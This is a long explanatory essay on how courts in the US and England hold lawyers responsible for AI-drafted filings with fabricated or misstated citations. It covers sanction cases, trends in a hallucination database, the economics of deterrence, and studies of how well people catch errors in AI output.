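The Supreme Court's fullest account of what a person who signs a court filing must do comes from a dispute about a film script. Ray LeFlore filed the suit on behalf of a client who accused Marvel and others of developing the script without permission. Documents with the client's signature gave that permission, so LeFlore alleged that the defendants had forged the signature. The trial judge found that the allegation had no basis in fact and that LeFlore had not investigated it sufficiently, and imposed a $100,000 sanction on his law firm. The judge later moved half of the sanction to LeFlore because the firm had not existed for much of the case.

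In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held 8–1 that Rule 11 allowed a sanction against LeFlore, the lawyer who signed the papers, but not against his firm. Justice Scalia wrote that a signer could not leave the duty to check a filing to "some trusted subordinate" or a partner, so the Court expected the rule to punish only the signer. By signing, a lawyer represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment".

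Scalia conceded that a firm would usually have more money to reimburse the victim, but he argued that lawyers would take more care if they knew the whole penalty would fall on them. Justice Marshall, dissenting, saw no conflict between holding the lawyer and the firm accountable. He argued that a lawyer might be more careful if a mistake could also cost the firm money, and that a firm at risk would monitor its lawyers. He wanted trial judges to choose the combination of penalties that would deter best in each case.

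The 1993 amendment largely gave Marshall what he wanted. A court must now hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Signers still could not delegate their duty, but the committee allowed judges to ask whether other lawyers, other firms or the client had a part in the violation. Judges can sanction these people in addition to the signer or, in unusual circumstances, instead. The committee's example is a government agency that restricts its lawyers' discretion.

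Scalia's account of the signature still held after the amendment, and it applies easily to AI. If Ana cannot leave the check to a partner, she cannot leave it to a second AI agent that reviews the first one's citations. She can use the second agent to find problems, but she has to judge the result herself. People who are not lawyers have the same duty. In *Business Guides* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs a court paper takes on a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to certify its truth and reasonableness.

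The committee tells judges to consider whether the signer depended on another lawyer, while Scalia held that a signer cannot pass on the duty. The two are compatible if reliance is part of an inquiry and does not replace it. A lawyer who takes over a case may reasonably accept a colleague's account of a witness interview, because repeating the interview could be difficult. Looking up a published decision takes a few minutes, so the lawyer has much less reason to accept somebody else's word for it.

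### Duties that apply without Rule 11

Rule 11 covers papers filed in federal trial courts, but not most documents that the parties exchange before trial. Elsewhere, courts have their own rules and an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings. The Fifth Circuit relied on this power in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026, when it ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing a brief with quotations, citations and assertions that the case law did not support.

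Lawyers also owe professional duties, which state authorities enforce by reprimanding, suspending or disbarring them. Most states base these duties on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it was the first national account of how the existing duties apply:

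- Competence requires a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task.
- Candour requires lawyers to review AI output, including its citations, before they give it to a court, and to correct any false statement they have already made.
- Supervision requires managers to set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervisors to make sure that lawyers and other staff know and follow them.

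State bars have since published their own guidance. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that Washington's advisory opinion covers competent use of AI and candour to courts. The article adds that a competent lawyer has to understand both the benefits and the risks of legal technology, and it describes invented citations as an increasingly known risk. This makes it hard for a lawyer to claim not to have known about it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer wrote his own drafts and asked ChatGPT to improve them. He said he had not known that it would add false material, but 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false. The appeal court fined him $10,000 and warned that lawyers should not file any citation, from AI or any other source, that they have not personally read and verified.

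The duty of candour forbids lawyers to make false statements "knowingly", but a lawyer who never checked a brief may not know that it contains any. The Nebraska Supreme Court interpreted that word broadly in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal decided in March 2026. The husband's brief was full of invented cases and false quotations from real cases and statutes. The court agreed with other courts that a lawyer acts knowingly if they consciously avoid the truth or fail to review a brief adequately.

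The ABA's model rules define "knowingly" as actual knowledge, which a tribunal may infer from the circumstances. Conscious avoidance is close to knowledge, since people rarely avoid a fact they do not suspect. But inadequate review is ordinary carelessness, so the Nebraska court went well beyond that definition by including it. The court did not really need to, because the lawyer had also left the false statements uncorrected until his opponent moved to strike the brief, and even then he defended most of them.

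### The same duty whether or not AI was used

The husband's lawyer in *Prososki* denied using AI and blamed careless copying from a legal database, a laptop with a cracked screen, and mistakenly filing the wrong draft. The judges did not believe that filing the wrong draft explained the errors, but they did not decide whether AI had produced them. Submitting fictitious authority breaks existing rules however it happens, and a simple search would have exposed it. The judges struck the brief, dismissed the appeal after checking the trial court's decision for plain error "in fairness to" the husband, and referred his lawyer for discipline. The following month the court suspended the lawyer after he admitted using AI, according to Antonio Jimenez, another lawyer, who counts 57 defective citations out of 63.

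On 4 December 2026 the same court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough. She could not explain how they got into the brief, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part. The court again did not decide where the citations came from, and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. It removed the two citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

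The court held both lawyers to the same duty but treated their briefs very differently. The second lawyer had fewer false citations and admitted them, and her client had a criminal conviction at stake. These are good reasons to strike two citations and leave the rest of her brief alone.

Other courts give credit for candour. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware contrasted the lawyers in *Mata* with one who "took full responsibility for his mistakes" and was not evasive. A federal magistrate judge in San José refused to sanction a lawyer who had promptly corrected a brief with an allegedly invented citation and whose firm had taken steps to prevent another, according to Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026). A judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write clear procedures for her firm, according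 to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

Courts punish lawyers much more severely when they repeat the error or hide it. Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt, sanctioned them $7,500 and referred them for discipline over what he called the "most egregious, inexplicable, and repeated" violations of Rule 11 he had seen. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the defendant's lawyer obscured and repeated his errors. The judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case without a decision on its merits.

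### Five lawyers behind one brief

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas made the most detailed attempt to divide responsibility among people who signed the same AI-written work. Sandeep Seth used AI to research and draft a brief for Lexos and did not check the results. His mother and aunt were in hospital at the time, and both later died. The brief contained errors, some of which also got into a second brief.

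Judge Julie Robinson checked each citation in the brief. The brief quoted a decision called *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which does not exist. Its case number belonged to a social security appeal that Robinson had presided over. Other cited cases were real but did not support the point. The brief relied on *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* to argue that courts should admit an expert whose opinion rests on a partly wrong reading of a patent, but in that case the Federal Circuit upheld a decision to exclude such an opinion. One citation stated the law correctly but attributed a quotation to the wrong case. Robinson listed this among the defects too, although the text of Rule 11 concerns whether the law supports an argument and does not mention citations.

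In its reply, Overstock had pointed out the errors, and eight days later Lexos asked to file a corrected brief. That would have been soon enough for the safe harbour if Overstock had served a motion for sanctions, but the safe harbour did not apply because Robinson had ordered the lawyers to show cause on her own initiative. She found that all five had violated Rule 11 by signing, and sanctioned four of them in proportion to their roles. The penalties below come from Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), except for Cooper's $1,000 fine, which is the remainder of the four lawyers' $12,000 total in *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026). FindLaw reports different amounts.

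| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Drafted most of the text with AI and did not verify it | $5,000; loss of his admission to the court; must report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer; never looked at the documents | $3,000; must certify his firm's new procedures |
| Kenneth Kula | Worked on the response to a different motion | $3,000 |
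| David Cooper | Local counsel; read the drafts on the day they were due but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell | Drafted some sections of the second brief | No further sanction |

Seniority explains the penalties better than the amount of work each lawyer did on the faulty text. Joe paid $3,000 without opening either brief, while Doell drafted part of one and paid nothing. FindLaw describes the lawyer who escaped a fine as a junior who had made a technical edit, whereas Joe was in charge of the case and could have had somebody check the citations.

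Cooper was local counsel, a common role because many US courts require lawyers from elsewhere to work with a member of that court's bar who signs alongside them. He received the drafts on the day of the deadline and read them in full. No citation caught his attention, so he relied on the lawyers he thought had written them, which was still a violation. According to FindLaw, one of the lawyers also promised not to serve as local counsel for 12 months.

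Courts expect local counsel to do more than sign filings. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (2026), Judge Kearney of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania wrote that members of the court's bar swear to ensure that out-of-town colleagues fully comply with its rules. But a breach does not always lead to a fine. In the Delaware ruling of November 2026, the court did not fine the local counsel who had received the brief at the last minute.

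Local counsel can also face large penalties. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a local lawyer who wilfully failed to "meaningfully participate" despite a warning from the court. He had to pay more than $14,000, which was 15 per cent of the defendants' fees and costs for one set of briefs. Together, these cases suggest that a lawyer who signs late and trusts a colleague will usually be in breach, and that the size of the penalty depends on whether the lawyer was warned and what they do once the error is discovered.

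### Two English cases

The English High Court distinguished more sharply between carelessness and dishonesty in *Ayinde* (June 2025), which dealt with two sets of false citations. In the first, a very junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases for a homeless man suing a London council. A judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. She denied using AI. The High Court did not accept her explanation and held that her conduct met the threshold for contempt of court.

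However, the court referred the lawyer to her regulator rather than starting contempt proceedings. Its reasons included her inexperience and unanswered questions about who had supervised her and whether the work was beyond her competence. It added that other lawyers should not treat this decision as a precedent.

In the second case, a solicitor filed material with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. His client had done the research with AI, and he had relied on it. The court harshly criticized him for depending on his client for legal research, but it did not think he had known the citations were false, so his conduct did not meet the threshold for contempt. It referred him to his regulator as well.

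English courts have a serious offence that requires a guilty state of mind, and lesser remedies for lawyers who failed to check. An American judge can reach similar results under Rule 11, but mostly by using discretion over the penalty. In *Ayinde*, the judges also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

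### Ana's brief under these rules

If Ana files the brief unread, as in case A, she violates Rule 11, because she has made no inquiry into a document she hasn't read. Joe did the same. Whether she also breaks the duty of candour depends on how a court reads "knowingly", but she does break it if she learns of the false statement and doesn't correct it.

In case B, where she checks every citation but misses one subtly misstated holding, she has probably complied. She read the authorities, as *Noland* requires, and the committee warned judges against hindsight and discouraged motions over "minor, inconsequential violations". A judge could still find that a careful lawyer would have noticed the error, depending on how subtle it was. California's appeal courts require accuracy, so she would have broken a rule there, but under *Shayan v. Shakib* they could fine her only if they found the violation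 unreasonable.

If she keeps relying on the misstated holding after somebody points out the mistake, the care she took at the start no longer protects her. Under Rule 11, she certifies a brief again each time she argues for it in court, based on what she knows by then.

Case C is the hardest. Ana's supervisor gave her an hour and told her to sign. The committee's list of circumstances includes the time available and dependence on another lawyer, which seems to help her. But courts have been reluctant to accept deadlines as an excuse. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana (2025) pointed out that it had needed less time to find a non-existent citation than the lawyer had to write the brief. In the Kansas case, Robinson noted that nobody had asked for an extension. In principle, Ana could have asked for one too, although her supervisor was in a much better position to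 do so.

Under the ABA's model rules, a junior lawyer remains bound by her duties when she acts on a supervisor's instructions. The exception is that she may follow the supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Whether to file unchecked citations is hardly arguable, so the exception would not cover her. The rules also make the supervisor responsible for a violation that he ordered.

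A court would therefore probably find Ana in breach, though the examples of Doell and the Delaware local counsel suggest that it might not fine her. Under the 1993 amendment, it could also sanction the supervisor and the firm, either along with Ana or instead of her. The committee had in mind institutions that leave their lawyers little discretion, and a junior who has an hour and has been told to sign is in a fairly similar position.

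### Strict responsibility or a duty of care?

In federal courts, the full-responsibility rule is best understood as strict attribution combined with a duty of care. Judges describe the rule in strict terms. They attribute a brief to whoever signed it, and in *Shayan*, *Prososki* and *Smith* they did not need to know where the false citations came from. But whether the signer broke a duty under Rule 11 depends on whether they took reasonable care, and the penalty varies with their role, state of mind and candour.

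Some rulings could be read to support a stricter view, that any false citation is a violation by everyone who signed. The Nebraska court treated a failure to review as a knowing falsehood. Robinson found Kula in breach over a brief he had not worked on, and Cooper in breach although he had read the drafts and noticed nothing wrong.

But none of these lawyers had checked the citations. The courts could treat the errors as proof of carelessness because a basic check would have caught them. In accident cases, this reasoning is called *res ipsa loquitur*. A barrel seldom falls out of a warehouse window unless somebody was negligent, so the fall is itself evidence of negligence. An invented case is evidence in the same way, but a subtly misstated holding is much weaker evidence because a careful reader can miss it. Farivar in *Shayan* declared that he had read every cited case, but he had left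 the quotations to his staff, so even his case does not show how a court would treat a lawyer who did the whole check herself.

Courts give credit for candour, which creates a difficulty for a lawyer who was careful but still filed an error. A careless lawyer does well to apologise at once. If Ana in case B insists that she was careful, she may be right, but she risks looking like the lawyers who made excuses. In *Shayan* the refusal to accept responsibility counted towards the penalty. To be fair to her, a judge has to distinguish between denying the error, which would be evasive, and denying that she was at fault. She can make that easier by admitting the mistake immediately, correcting it, and producing a record of what she read.

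As software catches more invented cases, the errors left in briefs will increasingly be real cases cited for the wrong point, and these disputes will become more common. Courts will then have to say how much checking is reasonable. *Noland* seems to require a lawyer to read every authority, while Formal Opinion 512 lets the amount of verification vary with the tool and the task. For a 20-citation brief, the difference may be a day's work. If a lawyer has to read all 20 decisions closely, the AI agent may save her little time, but if she reads only the passages the brief relies on, she may miss a later part of a decision that limits them.

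## Have sanctions reduced fabricated citations?

Although Rule 11 sanctions are meant to deter misconduct, court decisions about fabricated citations became more common for more than two years after *Mata v. Avianca*. The number of decisions began to fall in 2026. Some of that decline probably reflects fewer fabricated citations, but there is little evidence that sanctions caused it, and errors that are harder to notice may be replacing invented cases.

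### What the main database counts

Most of the figures come from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started in April 2025. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, which he describes as a judgment call.

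An entry in the database does not necessarily mean a penalty. Of 50 entries from two weeks in January 2026, 21 record a warning and only three record a sum of money.

The database omits fabrications that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before the judge learned of them, as Rule 11's safe harbour encourages. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares the database's US entries with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023 and calculates one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. This figure is a poor measure of how often AI drafts go wrong, because nobody knows how many of those cases involved AI. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) argues that fabrications are far more common than the reported cases suggest, since nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers said they used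 AI for legal research.

At the end of 2025 the database held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 it held 2,334. Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 are 462, 435, 376, and 117 so far in the fourth quarter.

### Mostly small firms and people without lawyers

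Lawyers are a minority of the people in the database. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the database's US entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK list, which includes suspected cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), he provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as people representing themselves and 18% as lawyers.

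Sanctions designed for lawyers will have less effect on people who represent themselves. Rule 11 applies to them too, but they have no licence or professional reputation to lose. They are also less likely to know that AI invents cases, and few of them can afford a commercial legal database.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the firms of the lawyers caught in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, dated June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyers at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved products from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted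 legal briefs* (2026) also reports that the people caught had mostly used chatbots.

The study does not show that small firms are more careless, because small practices make up much of the American legal profession and the study has no figures for how many AI-assisted briefs each type of firm files. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing because they have junior staff to check citations. Pfefferkorn attributes the pattern to the heavy caseloads and limited support of lawyers in small practices, which make a tool that promises to save time very attractive. If that is right, a fine punishes these lawyers for skipping a check but does not make it easier for them to find time for one.

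### Is the fall real?

Decisions often reach the database months after a court issues them. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an October 2026 version with 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The database had held only 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin had since added at least 227 older ones, an increase of nearly a third.

If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by the same proportion, it will rise from 376 to almost 500, more than the first quarter's current count. The first quarter's count will probably grow too, but by less, because Charlotin has had longer to find that quarter's decisions. So a reporting lag may explain some or all of the decline up to September.

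The fourth quarter is harder to explain this way. At its pace up to late November, it would end with about 200 decisions, and late additions would have to more than double that number to match the spring. That remains possible, because the newest decisions are the most likely to be missing. But the database has also grown more slowly. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 cases on 4 June, and Vaquill reported 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of five a day. From then until late November, the increase was about three and a half a day. A delay in reporting old decisions would not produce this slowdown unless the delay had become longer.

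A decline in recorded cases could also come from less searching. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that the upkeep of his database was "really starting to feel a bit too much". Searches can also fail without anyone noticing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how an alert for decisions about invented cases stopped working after Westlaw changed the wording of the notice it attaches to those decisions. There is no sign that Charlotin missed cases this way, but anyone who relied on the old wording would have seen a sudden and false decline.

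Judges may also have tired of the subject. A fabricated citation enters the database only if a judge writes about it, and judges have complained about the work. One in Texas wrote in 2025 that her court had few resources to spare for finding false citations, "let alone surveying the burgeoning caselaw on this subject". As the problem becomes routine, a judge might ignore a false citation or mention it only in passing, and then there would be no entry. Some judges already respond mildly. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that found false quotations and only reminded the lawyer to take care, although one judge wanted sanctions. That decision still discussed the problem, and nobody has counted the judges who said nothing.

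By contrast, the UK figures have risen. Lee's list grew from 76 entries in early September, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), to 100 in late October. These numbers are small, and Lee may have become better at finding cases, but the increase still makes it unlikely that fabricated citations are disappearing everywhere.

### Did penalties cause it?

*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) makes the most thorough case against deterrence. It reviews about 50 federal Rule 11 decisions on lawyers' AI-generated errors and finds that courts treated similar conduct differently. For example, a court in Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer who had cited three invented cases, while a court in New York did not sanction a lawyer who had cited the same number, because it found no bad faith. Other judges issued only warnings. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from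 $250 to $7,500. Orders to pay the opponent's legal fees were often larger, and the highest was $85,567.75.

Rodriguez judges these penalties by whether they are certain, severe and swift, the three conditions for punishment in deterrence theory. He concludes that Rule 11 has failed to deter lawyers. His main evidence is that cases kept increasing after *Mata*, but the decisions he reviewed run only to November 2025, before the number of cases fell.

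His inference was also weak at the time. If three times as many lawyers use AI and fabricated citations double, the average AI-assisted brief contains fewer of them even though the total has risen, and penalties might have contributed to that improvement. Likewise, the fall in 2026 does not show that penalties worked unless other explanations can be ruled out.

The timing is some evidence that sanctions deter fabricated citations. In April 2025 a New York judge described the usual range of sanctions as $1,500 to $5,000. By December, a court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opponents who found their false citations. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports about $145,000 in penalties for the first quarter of 2026. The number of decisions began to fall in the following quarter.

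However, penalties became larger without becoming more likely. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives US figures from Charlotin's database. In 2025, 97 of 524 cases (19%) led to monetary sanctions and 59 (11%) to disciplinary referrals. From January to late July 2026, 58 of 668 cases (9%) led to monetary sanctions and 21 (3%) to referrals. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a penalty. Even so, a lawyer who followed the figures would have had little reason to think punishment was becoming more likely.

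If fear of sanctions had driven the fall, lawyers' share of the cases should have shrunk, because they have more to lose than people who represent themselves. Vaquill counts 207 US entries involving lawyers from 2025, about 40% of Langham's total for that year, and 361 from 2026 up to mid-October. Subtracting Langham's figures for earlier years from Vaquill's 1,492 US entries leaves about 920 for 2026, of which lawyers account for 39%. This test is rough, since the two sources counted at different times and neither covers the last weeks of the decline, but the nearly unchanged share counts against deterrence as the main explanation.

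Deterrence also requires people to know they are taking a risk. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn studied, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce false results. A lawyer like that doesn't weigh a fine against the effort of checking. Publicity about sanctions may still warn such lawyers of the risk. But some lawyers did not learn even from experience. Five appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, one of them in four cases within 30 days.

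A proper test would compare courts that increased their penalties with courts that did not. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* notes that there is no central record of AI-related sanctions in federal courts, which makes it difficult to tell whether larger sanctions deter anyone.

### Did better software cause it?

Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". This would explain why lawyers and people representing themselves seem to have kept roughly the same shares of the total, since both groups use similar software.

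The best direct test only partly supports him. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 prompts for the kinds of documents that had got people into trouble in court, then looked up all of the more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations, and the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%. But the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

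These results show that a model's error rate alone does not determine how many false citations reach the courts. Cases multiplied in 2025, even though the models were much more accurate by then than in 2023. Wider use must have outweighed the improvement. The experiment ended before cases declined, so it can't show whether the 2026 models are responsible for the decline. It also covered only ChatGPT, not the research products that look up cases in a database.

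Software can also reduce false citations by catching them before filing, and a lawyer can now run a draft through a citation checker in minutes. This effect would be hard to separate from deterrence, since a firm may buy a checker because it has read about other firms' fines. On present evidence, better software is more likely to be the main cause, with penalties contributing to an extent that nobody has measured.

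### Fewer invented cases, more misdescribed ones

Better software may also be changing the type of error. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the October database (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Neither source shows how quickly the mix of errors is changing, but there are good reasons to expect a change.

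One reason is that an AI agent that can look up cases has little need to invent one, but it can still choose the wrong real case. Demir tested this with passages from court opinions in which the description of a cited case had been blanked out. A model had to pick the right description from a list or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer. Six text-generating models still picked a description in 38% to 86% of these passages. Most were cheap recent models, and stronger ones might do better, but the result suggests that models tend to choose something close when the right authority is missing.

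Misdescribed cases are also harder to detect. Simple citation checkers like the one Hicks describes miss them. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that a quick skim may seem to confirm such a citation, because the case is about a related area of law.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested AI agents as citation checkers. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and let the agents search legal databases. Nearly all the models found more than 80% of the non-existent cases. The best performer, GPT-5, also found 83% of the misstated holdings, while weaker models found only about half. But GPT-5 achieved this by raising many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so a lawyer using it would still have a lot to read.

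This makes the fall in Charlotin's figures less reassuring. Suppose lawyers file 100 fewer invented cases and 100 more misstated holdings. If opponents notice half of the invented cases and a tenth of the misstated holdings, courts will see 40 fewer errors, although the total has not changed. The misstated holdings may also do more harm, since a judge who doesn't discover the error may rely on it.

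### When does a penalty make checking pay?

A simple calculation shows why penalties may have little effect on a lawyer who thinks only about money. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose it costs Ana $600 to check the 20 citations in her brief, which is two hours' work at $300 an hour. Suppose also that 10% of AI drafts contain a fabrication, that opponents or judges catch half of those, and that a check would find them all. If she skips the check, she runs a 5% risk of a penalty. Checking saves her money only if

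penalty > cost of checking ÷ (share of drafts with a fabrication × chance that someone catches it)

which gives $600 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5) = $12,000. If better models reduce the share of drafts with a fabrication to 1%, the threshold rises to $120,000. So the more reliable the software becomes, the larger the penalty has to be to make checking worthwhile.

Actual fines are much lower. Vaquill found a sum of money in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest, about $110,000, was still below the second threshold. The gap is wider than these sums suggest, because the formula requires an average over all the lawyers who are caught, including those who get a warning. If only 27% of them pay anything, that group would have to pay about $45,000 each on average to reach even the first threshold.

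But lawyers can lose more than the fine. Some must pay their opponents' legal fees, though Vaquill's sums already include these. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and other lawyers have lost clients or been embarrassed in the press. Vaquill counts 116 entries with a professional sanction, about one in five. If each of these sanctions cost the lawyer $60,000 in lost work, the average cost of being caught would rise by about $12,000. That increase alone would almost justify checking if 10% of drafts contained a fabrication, but it would be only a tenth of the amount needed if 1% did.

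Many lawyers will check anyway, because they care about their clients or would be ashamed to mislead a judge. The calculation applies to lawyers who would check only to avoid a penalty, and it suggests that fines of a few thousand dollars give them little reason to do so.

### How much checking is worth its cost?

It doesn't follow that courts should impose fines of $120,000. Clients pay for the time lawyers spend checking citations, and that checking benefits society only if it prevents more harm than it costs.

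Fee awards give a rough idea of the harm. Most of those that Rodriguez lists fall between $4,000 and $25,000, and they cover only the opponent's costs. They leave out the judge's time and the risk of a wrong decision. In Georgia, for example, a trial court signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist. But courts probably award fees in the worse cases, so the awards may overstate the typical harm to opponents.

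Suppose the average fabrication does $10,000 of harm. If 10% of drafts contain one, a $600 check prevents $1,000 of expected harm and is worth making. If only 1% do, the same check prevents $100 of expected harm and wastes $500. In economic theory, the right penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of being caught, which here is $20,000. A lawyer facing that penalty would check in the first case but not the second, which is the best result for society. Existing fines are too low by this standard, but by less than the $120,000 threshold suggests.

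Cheaper checks are also worthwhile by this calculation. Software that can confirm for $10 that all 20 cases exist is worth using even if only 1% of drafts contain a fabrication. A lawyer could then spend her reading time on the citations that matter most to the argument, and read everything when a client's liberty is at stake. This practice is closer to the flexible approach of the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 than to *Noland*.

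Checking citations costs more for people who represent themselves. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, and the free ones are incomplete, according to Liu and colleagues, who warn that rising sanctions could lead these litigants to give up on AI even though they may have the most to gain from it. In Canada, a single free public database holds judgments from every court, so one tribunal could reasonably say that verifying a case took only "a simple search". Better public access like this would probably help unrepresented litigants more than larger fines would.

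Private and social incentives differ most for misstated holdings. If one draft in ten contains a misstated holding that does $10,000 of harm, two hours of reading saves society more than it costs. But if opponents and judges notice only a tenth of these errors, Ana would need to expect a penalty of more than $60,000 for a noticed error before the reading paid for itself.

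## Can people reliably check the AI work they adopt?

The estimate of when checking is worthwhile depends on the assumption that a lawyer who checks a brief finds every error in it. The full-responsibility rule depends on a similar assumption, because a penalty can only prevent errors that people are able to find. Experiments with doctors, programmers and online workers suggest that people catch obvious errors fairly often and subtle ones much less often. People probably also get worse at catching errors as the software improves.

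### Existence, support and reasoning

Ana has to confirm that each case in her brief exists and supports the statement she cites it for. She also has to judge whether the whole argument is sound and whether it leaves out anything important.

Checking whether a cited court case exists is mechanical. An American case citation gives the parties' names, the volume and first page of a published series, the court and the year, and all of these have to match the case on record. Anyone with the right database can look them up, and two people who do so should get the same answer.

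Checking whether a cited source supports a claim requires reading the source. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that does not support this. Experts mostly agree on such errors once they look. When Liu and colleagues built their test of citation checkers, a second expert reviewed 40 of their labels for misstated holdings and agreed with 95% of them, and the rest were borderline.

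Reasoning errors are the hardest to find, because every citation in the brief may be accurate. Hicks describes tests in which the strongest models conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Ana needs her own idea of what the brief should say to notice a missing argument, so this check can take almost as much thought as writing it. The only remedy Hicks offers is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

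*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a simpler task. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The original table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. They were not emissions experts, and a lawyer should do better with the rules of her own field, but the drop is large given that everything they needed was on the screen.

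The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus had no consistent effect. It was small and hard to win, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a fine of several thousand dollars. A result more relevant to lawyers is that participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a wrong one let more errors through. A lawyer who rejects a misstated holding has far more work to do, since she must find another authority or rewrite the argument, perhaps on the day of the deadline.

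### Doctors, programmers and lawyers

People tend to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

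NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT. The effect on those who did was therefore probably larger than the overall effect. Every physician had access to AI advice of some kind, so the trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice.

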